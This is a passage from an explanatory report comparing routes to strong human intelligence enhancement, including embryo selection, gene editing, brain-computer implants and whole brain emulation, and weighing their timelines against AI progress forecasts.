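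He starts from a published score that explains more than 12% of the variance in IQ, and cautiously rounds this down to one ninth. The correlation between the score and IQ is then one third. If scientists could make a cell whose score was ten standard deviations above average, the expected IQ would be 10 × ⅓, or 3.3 standard deviations above average, a gain of 50 points. The formula is the same as for embryo selection, with a score of ten standard deviations instead of the 1.54 that parents get from ten embryos.

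The correlation is the weak point of this estimate because the score may be less accurate within families. Merchant's education score explains 15% of the variance overall but only 5% within families. If this score's explained variance fell by the same proportion, the gain would drop from 50 points to about 29. If it fell only a little, as Herasight says happens with its own score, the gain would stay close to 50.

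Benson-Tilsen prefers a method that avoids making embryos in every round. Scientists would induce cells to divide in the way that produces eggs and sperm, which shuffles the parental genes and leaves each new cell with half of them. They would pick the cells with the best scores, fuse them in pairs, and repeat the process. He guesses that this could produce a score more than ten standard deviations above the average in a few months, for very roughly $100,000. It depends on growing the cells with half the genes in culture, and nobody has yet developed a technique for that. He also describes choosing the best individual chromosomes and assembling them in one cell. Both methods would still need to produce a cell with the right chemical marks, unless scientists could use chromosomes from natural eggs, sperm or embryos that already have them.

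### Editing embryos

Editing could in principle avoid the repeated rounds of selection by writing the favourable variants directly into an embryo. CRISPR, the best-known editing tool, uses a guide molecule to find a chosen stretch of DNA and an enzyme to cut it. Newer tools can change single letters without cutting both strands. The first known babies from edited embryos, born in China in 2018, had edits aimed at one gene. Intelligence depends on thousands of variants, so editors would have to make many changes in the same embryo, a process called multiplex editing.

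A simplified example shows how many edits a large increase in IQ could require. If 10,000 variants with equal effects accounted for half the variance in IQ, and the favourable and unfavourable versions were equally common, each favourable copy would add about 0.15 points. Raising an embryo's expected IQ by 30 points would then take about 200 edits. If each edit had an independent 99% chance of success, all 200 would succeed in only about 13% of embryos. Real effects are unequal, so editors could make fewer edits by starting with the variants that have larger effects. They would still need to make far more edits accurately than were needed in 2018.

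Editors would also need to know which variants to change, which is harder than choosing among embryos. When parents choose an embryo, they get whole stretches of chromosome, including any causal variants near the markers in the score. Editing only a marker has no effect, because the causal variant near it stays the same. Polygenic scores that are accurate enough for choosing embryos can therefore be poor guides for editing them. Repeated selection has a milder version of this problem, because each round of recombination separates some markers from the causal variants and makes the score less accurate.

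Editing stem cells would be safer than editing embryos directly, and it would be the safest way to make many edits. Scientists could grow many copies of an edited cell, read their DNA, and discard any with errors before making a child. But they would then have to turn the chosen cell into an egg, a sperm or an embryo, which requires solving the problem of the chemical marks. Repeated selection depends on the same missing step.

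### Editing the brains of adults

Editing the brain cells of adults would avoid the wait for an embryo to grow up, and adults, unlike embryos, can consent. Doctors would have to deliver editing tools to a large share of the brain's neurons, perhaps inside modified viruses or tiny fat particles, and make the same favourable changes in each cell.

Benson-Tilsen thinks the editing tools would be difficult to deliver, and points out that they also damage DNA. His more fundamental objection is that the edits would come too late, because some of the relevant genes are active only while the brain is developing and some periods for learning have passed. He also expects that many cells would not receive the edits. His optimistic upper limit for the method is a gain of two to three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points.

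That ceiling would count as strong enhancement, but the evidence for it is much weaker than for embryo selection. Polygenic scores come from comparing people who have carried their variants since conception, so they can't separate the benefit of having a variant at thirty from the benefit of having it in the womb. If most of the effect comes from how the brain develops, editing an adult would achieve very little even if every neuron received every edit. Researchers could test the effect sooner in adults than in embryos because they would not have to wait for anyone to grow up, but nobody has yet shown that such edits raise a healthy adult's intelligence.

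Benson-Tilsen lists two other biological methods for adults. One would use signalling molecules to restore a childlike capacity for learning or to activate problem-solving in more of the brain. He says he hasn't studied it enough to know whether it makes sense. The other would transplant more than 100 million lab-grown neurons into the brain. The surgery would be risky, and nobody knows how to make neurons of high enough quality. Long-distance connections in the brain might also limit problem-solving, in which case extra neurons would not help much. He considers stimulant drugs, brain training and better sleep far too weak to produce strong enhancement.

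### Adding up effects outside the observed range

All the large estimates assume that genetic effects keep adding up. This is a good approximation within the normal range, which is why polygenic scores work. But in the example with 10,000 variants, an average person already has half of the 20,000 possible favourable copies. Under the additive formula, a person with all of them would have an expected IQ 1,500 points, or 100 standard deviations, above the average. Nobody thinks such a mind is possible, so the formula has to break down somewhere between the people we can observe and that genome, and no data show where.

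Animal breeding provides some evidence that the formula can hold far outside the starting range. By selecting on many small genetic effects, breeders have produced chickens several times heavier than 1950s chickens of the same age. Many of these birds also have leg and heart problems. Breeders could detect and correct for such problems in each generation because they weighed and examined adult birds before choosing the next parents. Repeated selection in a laboratory would run through five or ten generations without producing any adults. If the score became inaccurate in the second round, scientists would find out only when the final child developed.

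Side effects are likely for a more general reason, which Benson-Tilsen calls "Algernon's law". If a simple genetic change could make people more intelligent, and intelligence helped them to have children, the change should already be common. Its rarity suggests that it has a drawback. He suggests several possible exceptions. Evolution removes slightly harmful mutations slowly, so stronger selection could remove more of them. Some drawbacks may also have stopped mattering, since a brain that uses more energy is much less of a burden when food is plentiful. These are good reasons to think that some gains would have few side effects, but they don't show which variants would produce those gains.

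Genes often affect several traits, so selecting for intelligence also shifts other traits. MeteoWeb mentions analyses that link selection for educational success to a higher incidence of bipolar disorder. Choosing the best of ten embryos should have only small side effects, because the parents could have had any of those children anyway. Raising the score to ten standard deviations above the average would shift every correlated trait much further. Scientists could include those traits in the score and select against the harmful ones, but this would reduce the gain in intelligence and protect only against the effects they knew about.

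### Which thresholds genetic enhancement could reach

Parents can already raise their child's IQ by an average of about 5 points by selecting among five usable embryos, or about 7 with ten, if the companies' accuracy claims are right and the family is of European descent. On top of the cost of IVF, Nucleus charged $5,999 for the screening service it announced in 2025, according to Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* reports that one woman said she spent about $10,000 to have the company screen her embryos.

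A small rise in average IQ can greatly increase the share of people with very high IQs. If every child gained 7 points, the share with an IQ above 145 by today's standards would rise from one in 740 to about one in 180. But that would require every couple to use IVF and have ten usable embryos. Even then, no individual's gain would be large enough to count as strong enhancement.

Repeated selection and stem-cell editing are the most likely ways to gain 30 to 50 IQ points, and both depend on making healthy human eggs, sperm or embryos from cultured cells. If scientists could do this, today's polygenic scores might be accurate enough. Editing embryos directly could avoid this step, but only with much better knowledge of which genetic variants affect intelligence and far more reliable editing tools. The case for editing adults depends on Benson-Tilsen's guess about the largest gain it could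 produce.

Even strong enhancement would leave most people within the present human range, since a 50-point gain would take an average person only to an IQ of 150. The children of more intelligent parents would score higher, but if children inherit only the additive half of their parents' advantage, two parents with IQs of 145 would have children who average perhaps 122. Adding 50 points would raise that average to about 172, a level that roughly 5,000 people alive today should reach.

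To reach superhuman intelligence, scientists would have to go well beyond that, to the ten generations of selection in Shulman and Bostrom's table or to Benson-Tilsen's seven standard deviations. A child with a 50-point gain would be the first direct evidence of whether the additive formula still holds for changes that large.

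## How far computers, implants and brain emulation could extend human minds

While genetic enhancement changes the brain itself, machines could extend the minds of living adults. A person can work beside a computer, have one wired into the brain, or serve as the pattern for a computer model that no longer needs a brain. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) distinguishes, as Engelbart did, between improving a person and giving that person better tools. The distinction matters because the combined performance of a person and a machine can keep improving while the person contributes less and less.

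### Working in teams

By 1993, chess programs could beat almost every human player, and Vinge wondered how a person might use such a program to play better than the program alone. He proposed letting teams of humans and computers enter some chess tournaments, hoping this would help research on intelligence amplification as admitting computers had helped AI research. He also thought decision-support programs behaved too much like oracles, and he wanted users to guide the programs as well as take their advice.

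In 1998, Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played a match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in which each man could use a computer. It ended 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers, and he concluded that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. In 2005, two American amateurs with three computers won an online "freestyle" tournament, in which teams could combine people and machines however they liked. Some of their rivals were grandmasters with computers of their own. The amateurs were good at steering their programs towards the positions that needed a deeper search. So for some years after the computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, a person and a machine together could outplay a machine alone, and the person didn't have to be a great chess player.

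Chess programs have since become so strong that a human who overrules one is usually making a mistake. In correspondence chess, players may use programs and have days to think about each move, and nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws. Even the best players now rarely beat opponents who just copy a program's moves, which suggests that human players add little. The draws alone wouldn't show this, because perfect play may also lead to a draw.

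Other kinds of work show a similar pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

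The likely reason is that people have to know when to trust the AI. People who were good at recognizing birds could also tell when the AI had misidentified one. People who were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews overruled the AI when it was right. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they mostly tested systems far weaker than today's. If the pattern holds, better AI will turn more combinations from gains into losses. Combinations did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, than on decisions, but those tasks made up only about a tenth of the evidence.

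People can also misjudge how much a machine is helping them. In 2025, METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks from software projects they knew well. The programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. Programming tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown probably doesn't apply to current ones. The misjudgement is harder to dismiss, because better software doesn't automatically make its users better at judging how much it helps them.

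A human partner's judgement can also decline through lack of use. Budzyń and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found a growth fell from 28.4% before the AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomized, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial with nearly a thousand Turkish school pupils. Compared with pupils who had no AI, those given an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more mathematics practice problems correctly but scored 17% lower in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. Teams can therefore be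 designed to preserve human skill, but people who simply take the answers may lose the ability that made them useful partners.

### What implants record and transmit

A brain-computer interface passes signals directly between a brain and a computer, though most current implants only send signals out of the brain. Neuralink, co-founded by Elon Musk, uses a surgical robot to insert flexible threads of electrodes into the part of the brain that controls the hands and arms. The electrodes pick up the activity of nearby neurons. As the user tries to move a hand, software learns which patterns of activity go with which movements and uses them to move a cursor. The device detects attempts to move from activity in one small area of the brain, and doesn't read thoughts in general.

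Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a summary of Neuralink's announcements, reports that 21 people had the company's implant by late January 2026. Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reports that by November the number had passed 30 and US regulators had approved a pivotal trial, whose results can support an application to sell the device. The participants have paralysis or other severe disabilities, and no regulator has approved the implant for general use.

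Engineers measure the speed of a brain-computer interface in bits, or two-way choices, per second. Neuralink says that an able-bodied person with a mouse averages 8 to 10 bits per second. It reports that several participants have reached this range with its implant, and that one exceeded 10 in his first week. It also reports that participants have typed up to 40 words per minute by imagining finger movements. Devices that don't require surgery are much slower. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, users of a non-invasive device managed 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second, against 4.8 to 6.4 with a mouse. The two sources give different mouse scores, so they probably didn't measure quite the same thing, but within this study the mouse was more than ten times as fast as the non-invasive device.

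*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) cites work by other research groups, including an implant that decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters per minute and another that decoded attempted speech at 62 words per minute, about half the speed of an advanced typist. These are great gains for someone who can't move or speak. But the best of these devices roughly match what a healthy person does with a mouse or keyboard, so they restore lost abilities and don't yet extend anyone's intellect.

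### The case for merging with AI

Musk wants implants to do much more than this. As Erler and Müller summarize his reasoning, AI will keep improving until it makes humans obsolete, unless people radically augment themselves by merging with it. In *The Merge*, a profile of Neuralink's first patient, Vance writes that Musk thinks the man may foreshadow a future in which humans and machines become one. Musk considers the body the main obstacle. He has said that people have "a bandwidth problem" because their fingers are too slow, and that a fast enough connection would let them live in symbiosis with AI.

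Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a related argument in a 2017 essay also called *The Merge*. He expected conflict between any two species that want the same thing when only one can have it, and thought a merger was probably the best outcome people could hope for. He wrote that it might involve electrodes in the brain or just a very close friendship with a chatbot, and that it had already begun with smartphones. But if using a phone counts as merging, billions of people have already merged with machines without becoming superhuman. Musk makes the more definite claim that a faster connection would make a person much more capable.

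Zheng and Meister tested that claim by estimating how much information human behaviour carries. An advanced typist produces 120 words per minute, or about ten characters per second. Because English is predictable, each character carries only about one bit, which puts the typist's output at about 10 bits per second. Pressing a key harder adds no information, because it doesn't change the text.

Slow fingers don't seem to be what limits people to about 10 bits per second. In blindfolded Rubik's Cube contests, competitors study the scrambled cube before putting on the blindfold and solving it, which separates perception from movement. In a record solve of 12.78 seconds, the competitor spent about 5.5 seconds looking at the cube. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second. Competitors spend about as long looking at the cube as turning it, whereas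 they should spend far longer turning it if their hands were the bottleneck. Across a dozen activities, estimates range from about 5 bits per second for memorizing binary digits to 30–50 for recognizing objects, so 10 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. By comparison, the light-sensitive cones of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second.

Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second however many electrodes it had, and that a telephone would work just as well. Even an infinitely fast connection would save a doctoral student only about 0.14% of the time a thesis takes. Typing 80,000 words at 120 words per minute takes about 11 hours, and the student spends the rest of a four-year, full-time doctorate, or about 8,000 hours, working out what to write.

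### Objections to the 10-bit estimate

The estimate leaves out the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, told The New York Times (2024) that including them would make the rate vastly higher. But he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks, which are what matter for intellectual work.

Matt Angle heads Paradromics, a company that develops implants, so he has a commercial interest in fast connections. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he accepts that people make decisions slowly but argues that implants still need high data rates. A number plate takes only a few bytes to transmit, yet a camera with eight pixels can't read one. Angle adds that someone with a robotic arm may want to control its movements and not just tell it to fetch a drink. These are good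 reasons to build better implants for patients, but they aren't evidence that a better implant would help anyone think faster.

A more serious objection is that every estimate comes from people using their natural senses and bodies, so the brain might contain a much faster stream of plans or ideas that never gets out. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) regards this as an open empirical question but doubts that such a stream exists. As mammals evolved, their brains grew several thousandfold in volume, while the rhythms of their electrical activity stayed much the same. Jiang relates this to the neuroscientist György Buzsáki's suggestion that the brain has to keep time with muscles, whose basic chemistry hardly varies among mammals. If this speculative idea is right, human thought is adapted to the speed of the human body, and bypassing the body would not give access to a much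 faster stream of thought.

Jiang also argues that reading more of the brain creates extra work for the user. An implant in the language areas may pick up words that a person is about to say, but also words that the person is reading, imagining or deliberately holding back. The user therefore has to choose and confirm which words count as a message. Software can save time by predicting whole sentences for the user to approve, and Jiang expects real gains from this, but more of the message then comes from the software.

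Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, uses a simple model to derive a similar limit. He assumes that only the brain can do the processing that makes a person's consent genuine. Information can't flow between the brain and the machine faster than the brain can handle it, so the person's capacity to consent has a fixed maximum, however powerful the machine becomes. This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, but it matters in practice. If a machine makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions per second and its user can process 10 bits per second, the user can approve at most 1% of them, and far fewer if each one needs thought.

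### Sending information into the brain

An implant could also send information into the brain, but Bostrom raised several objections to this in *Superintelligence* (2014). Brain surgery carries risks such as infection and bleeding, and people can get most of the benefits from a screen instead. The eyes already send the brain about 10 million bits per second, and interpreting this information is the slow step. Brains also lack a common format for storing ideas, so engineers could not simply copy a concept from one brain to another like a computer file.

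Vinge had been more hopeful in 1993. He thought that even 100 bits per second would help stroke patients a great deal, and that connecting to the optic nerve might provide about a million bits per second. Zheng and Meister put the optic nerve's capacity at up to 100 million. Even the lower estimate is about 100,000 times what a person can act on, which supports Bostrom's point. Vinge also recognized that electrodes on the optic nerve would only use a path the brain already has. Adding a new path would be far harder, and he suggested trying it in animal embryos, so that the brain could develop with the connection in place. In humans, this approach would take most of a generation, as genetic enhancement would.

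Some recent evidence weakens Bostrom's objection about formats, at least for movement. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* (2026) reports that Neuralink trained a decoding model on one participant and transferred it to another with 99% of the model unchanged, and that it worked better than the second participant's existing model. So brains may encode hand movements similarly enough for software to reuse what it learned from one person with another. But people have similar hands and move them similarly, whereas a concept such as natural selection depends on what each person has learned. Jiang doubts that engineers could transfer even a physical skill directly. One pianist's brain activity would have to suit another's hands, muscles, senses and experience, and it would not include the corrections that the second pianist has to learn by playing.

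An implant might also connect parts of the same brain, which would largely avoid the 10-bit limit because the extra information would not have to leave the brain as behaviour. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen notes that long-distance wiring makes up about half of the human brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's, and takes this as a sign that communication between brain areas matters for intelligence. He thinks a major improvement in problem-solving would probably need more than a million artificial connections. Present implants provide fewer than 10,000, and their electrodes kill more neurons than they record. Connecting two people's brains might need about a hundredth as many connections, but he is not sure this would make the pair much better at solving hard problems. These are guesses, and nobody has shown that added wiring of either kind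 makes a healthy person more intelligent.

So far, the closest thing to Musk's merger is a prototype that Neuralink has tested with one person. According to CHIP's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026), a participant who had lost the ability to speak used his implant to give instructions to Grok, an AI agent that can carry out tasks on a computer. He also phoned his wife, using a synthetic voice. Neuralink has not published figures for the prototype's speed or accuracy. Anyone with a keyboard can give Grok the same instructions, and Grok does the same share of the work either way.

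Such a user contributes a choice of goals. This can be valuable even at a low bit rate, because a choice between two research programmes takes only one bit to convey and can determine how a thousand people spend the next decade. Ashby's idea of amplifying selection also relied on a few well-placed choices. But the user's choices improve the result only if they are better than the ones the machine would have made. In chess, the choices of human partners eventually stopped being better than the machine's.

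### How to emulate a brain

If the brain itself limits human thought, getting past that limit means changing or replacing the brain. Whole brain emulation would replace it with a detailed computer model. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation has to produce them by reproducing the brain's internal causes and effects at some chosen level of detail.

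A language model trained on somebody's diary may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if someone asks about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make up an answer. An emulation would recall the memory or report that there was none. The diary doesn't contain nearly enough information to reconstruct the writer's brain, so emulation has to start from the brain itself.

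The process has three stages:

1. **Scanning.** After the person's death, technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope.
2. **Translation.** Software follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of every neuron and every connection. Researchers then have to work out how strong each connection is and how each cell responds to signals.
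3. **Simulation.** A computer runs the model and connects it to a real or virtual body, which supplies sensations and carries out movements.

For the second stage, researchers also need recordings of activity from living brains, because a map shows which neurons are connected but not exactly how they behave. The table shows how far this work had progressed in five species, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

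| Species | Connections mapped | Neurons recorded at once | What models can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About ten complete maps | About half | Reproduce basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | Complete adult maps from both sexes | Tens of thousands | Predict how circuits for feeding and grooming respond |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain scanned, corrections under way | About 80% of the brain | Reproduce some eye and swimming responses |
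| Mouse | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | About a million, or 1% | Imitate parts of the cortex, with much of the wiring inferred |
| Human | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | Tiny samples, from patients | Test whether computers can run a network of this size |

The human sample contained about 16,000 identified cells, and people had fully checked only 104 of them.

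### How far away a human emulation is

Scanning is becoming much cheaper. Reconstructing one neuron cost an estimated $16,500 for the first roundworm map and about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 each, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and more complicated than a young fish's. The cost would have to fall about a thousandfold to bring a human scan below $10 billion. The images would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), though new methods can compress them up to 128 times. The finished model could be far smaller. Zheng and Meister estimate that about 50 terabytes would be enough to record the strength of every connection in the brain.

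Computing power is probably not the main obstacle to brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a mouse brain would take about 0.1 petaflops, or 10¹⁴ calculations per second, which a single modern AI chip can supply, and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, several times what one chip has. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons, so at the same requirements per neuron, emulating it would take about 120 petaflops and 1 to 2.5 petabytes of memory. Large clusters of chips have already run simplified networks approaching this size. Memory and the connections between chips limit these clusters more than processing speed does. These estimates use simple model neurons, and the requirements would be far higher if a faithful emulation had to track individual molecules.

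The hardest part of brain emulation is finding out how each neuron behaves. No method has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once while capturing every signal they send, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to remain extremely difficult in mammals. Scanning destroys the brain, so researchers will have to infer how a person's neurons behaved from the scanned structure. The proposed solution is to learn how structure determines activity in worms, flies and fish, where scientists can measure both, and then apply the same rules to larger brains. This may fail if human neurons follow rules that can't be learned from the smaller animals.

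Nobody knows how much biological detail a brain emulation needs. Hormones, the brain's many non-neuronal cells and the chemicals that adjust how groups of neurons respond may all matter. Benson-Tilsen thinks scientists have some grasp of what happens in a neuron within a second but know very little about processes that last longer than about five seconds, which he considers essential for thought. An emulation without these slower processes might answer a simple question correctly but be unable to learn anything from the conversation. Such an error would be hard to trace because the first full test would require a complete emulation, which would be very expensive.

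Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. More money and staff might speed up progress considerably, but no one has produced a validated emulation of even the roundworm, which has 302 neurons.

### A human mind that runs as software

A successful emulation would be both an enhanced human and a machine. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, assume that it would begin with all the memories, personality traits and values of the person whose brain was scanned, and then develop separately through its own experiences. It would contain no living part of that person. The person would supply the design of the mind and everything it had learned before the scan, while its speed, the number of copies and its further development would depend on the computer.

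Brain emulation would make expertise easier to reproduce. Training a surgeon or a physicist takes decades, but once one had been emulated, making another would take only as long as copying the file, provided there was hardware to run it. The million von Neumanns in the earlier thought experiment would then require one scan instead of a million births, though the copies would share the same blind spots and might be less inventive together than a million different people.

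An emulation running a thousand times faster than a brain would still be limited to 10 bits per second of simulated time, but it would produce about 10,000 bits per second of real time. No implant could achieve this while an ordinary brain still had to make the decisions.

Editing an emulation could raise the quality of the mind as well as its speed. Researchers could inspect every part of the emulation, change one part in one copy, and compare that copy with an unchanged one on the same problems. At a thousand times normal speed, they could observe 20 years of the edited mind's development in about a week, whereas the designers of an edited embryo have to wait 20 years. The emulated brain could also grow larger than any skull would allow. These edits could alter what the mind wants, and researchers would need to check for this.

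Researchers would still not know which changes would make an emulated mind more intelligent. Genetic selection can favor variants that intelligent people already carry without anyone understanding how those variants work, but there are no natural examples to copy for an emulation with a redesigned memory or twice as much cortex. Any improvement other than running emulations faster or making more of them would have to come from experiments on the first emulation and its copies.

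## Which route would arrive first, and how each affects the other

In 1993, Vinge wrote that amplifying human intelligence was very likely "a much easier road" to superhuman minds than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans. He thought engineers could improve a mind that already worked, while AI researchers would have to work out what people really are and then build a machine that is all of that.

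He also offered a precedent that he called conjectural. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had speculated that biological life began as an adjunct to a more primitive kind of life based on growing crystals, and the biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that partnerships between organisms are a major force in evolution. A new kind of mind might likewise grow out of an old one. But in Cairns-Smith's theory, life eventually stopped needing the crystals, so the example fits a future in which machines begin as aids to human thought and later stop needing it.

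### Whether anyone can upgrade a brain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the dangers of superhuman AI, reached the opposite conclusion in a 2008 book chapter. He compared making an AI to building a Boeing 747 from scratch, and enhancing a human to scaling up a bird or grafting jet engines onto it. He expected AI to be easier because evolution did not select for brains that people could modify. The parts of the brain evolved to work within narrow limits, and a change in the balance of its signalling chemicals can be enough to cause schizophrenia. If he is right, Vinge's first premise can be true and still give enhancement little advantage, because most changes to a working brain would break it.

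Yudkowsky's argument is strongest against brain emulation. Simulating a brain in biological detail takes far more computing power than the brain uses for thinking. Before researchers could scan a whole brain, they would also have had detailed pictures of its circuits for some years. To make the emulated mind more intelligent, they would then have to learn what those circuits contribute to intelligence. By that time, he argued, they would have much more computing power than an AI needs, and probably a better science of the mind, so somebody would already have built an AI.

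Genetic selection largely escapes this objection because researchers can score genomes for intelligence without knowing how to design a brain. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* says that genetic approaches "copy nature's work". Breeders have made chickens much heavier through selection, but they have not produced anything like a 747. Selection can improve a trait without an understanding of how it works, but nobody knows whether it can raise intelligence enough to produce a superhuman mind.

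*Wisdom of Nature* offers a way to judge which upgrades are likely to be easy. Before trying a drug to improve memory, for example, researchers should ask why people don't already have better memories. The answer may be a hidden drawback, as with Benson-Tilsen's "Algernon's law", and the upgrade is more promising if that drawback no longer matters. Human enhancement, which Vinge considered the easier road, is therefore easier for some improvements than for others.

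Yudkowsky also questioned whether the early gains from enhancement would provide anything new. Raising an average person to an IQ of 140 is very different from taking a Nobel laureate beyond the human range, and the world already has plenty of people at 140. He suggested that the same effort might be better spent finding and employing an exceptionally intelligent person. This is a good objection to producing a few bright children, but it is weaker against producing a million people as able as von Neumann, because nobody could find that many by searching.

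### Machines that nobody fully understands

Vinge and Yudkowsky disagreed about which route was easier, but both expected AI researchers to need a deep understanding of intelligence. Developers of today's leading systems built them without that understanding. They train a large network on enormous amounts of human writing, adjusting billions of numerical settings to improve its predictions, and can't explain in detail how the finished network reaches its answers. Because they didn't need a deep understanding of intelligence, the main reason for thinking that AI would be the harder route no longer holds.

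Bostrom warned in an article for The Conversation, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), that routes to AI that borrowed loosely from the brain or relied on huge amounts of computing could succeed without anyone fully understanding the result. He preferred a mathematical route because programmers would have to understand what they were doing.

Training on human writing also resembles the shortcut that Vinge recommended for humans. Developers started from what evolution had already achieved, but they copied what brains produce instead of modifying brains. People disagree about how far this shortcut goes. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, pointed out that animal breeding works even though breeders understand little of animals' inner workings, which suggests that AI development might work too. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential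 risk*, Benson-Tilsen replied that breeders choose from a pool of genomes that evolution has already optimized, whereas AI developers have no such pool of minds. He would expect AI much sooner if developers were remixing whole brain emulations. Human writing is a partial substitute for that pool, since it contains the results of much thinking but only some of the thinking itself.

In his 2014 book, Bostrom distinguished how predictable a route is from how fast it is. According to *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, he thought that biological enhancement and brain emulation would both probably succeed after enough gradual progress in existing technology. He thought the path to AI was less clear and the final advance might come suddenly. He did not claim to know which route would come first, but he wrote in the article that the ultimate limits of machines far exceed those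 of any biological brain, however enhanced.

Vinge had also become less hopeful about biology. In the notes for a 2010 talk, *The Technological Singularity*, he kept his prediction of 2005 to 2030 and described the routes as developing together and influencing one another. But he wrote that biological life "doesn't have legs" in this context, and that networks of people and computers can include only a few billion people, while the machines in them have much more room to grow. Humans might still be the easiest starting point, but he no longer expected them to supply most of the later progress.

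### The time a child needs to grow up

If parents select an embryo in late 2026, the child will be born in 2027 and turn 25 in 2052. Most scientists begin independent research no earlier than about that age. Selection would also add only about 5 to 7 IQ points, far short of superhuman intelligence. Strong enhancement requires making healthy eggs, sperm or embryos from cultured cells, which scientists cannot yet do. If they achieved that in 2036, the first strongly enhanced people would turn 25 in about 2062.

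These dates are consistent with an earlier forecast. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom concluded that embryo selection alone might have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years, to 2064.

Methods for adults avoid the wait for a child to grow up, but Benson-Tilsen doubts that they would be ready sooner without an enormous research effort. Genetic researchers can learn from data on people who already exist. A team testing a new brain treatment has to wait perhaps a year to see whether a volunteer has become more intelligent, and the volunteer may score higher on the second test just from having taken the first. Animal experiments can show whether a treatment is safe but not whether it improves human reasoning. If a team needs ten rounds of testing and each takes two years, adult enhancement would take 20 years to develop,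 nearly as long as raising a child.

AI systems improve much faster. METR measures a system by the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this length at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A later update put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers 16 hours the limit of what its current tasks can measure reliably. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says this length is doubling roughly every four months.

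At that rate, systems would go from 16 hours to 2,000 hours, a full working year, in seven doublings. They would get there around the middle of 2028, when a child selected today would be about one. But the tasks are mostly in software and have results that METR can score, and a system that fails half the time is not a dependable researcher. The trend could also slow. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* presents the Oxford researcher's list of 14 common errors, and this calculation makes two of them: it extrapolates a trend that has no clear finish line, and it assumes that developers can keep increasing their inputs at the same rate.

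### What the forecasters expect

Another error on Ord's list is using the same term to forecast very different things. The term here is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, expects an automated coder around 2028 to 2030. Such a system could take over the programming at an AI company, and it could arrive well before AGI.

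The Forecasting Research Institute uses a much more demanding test, in which AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is not mainly physical. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. If it did arrive by then, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding forecasting record, expected it in 2047.

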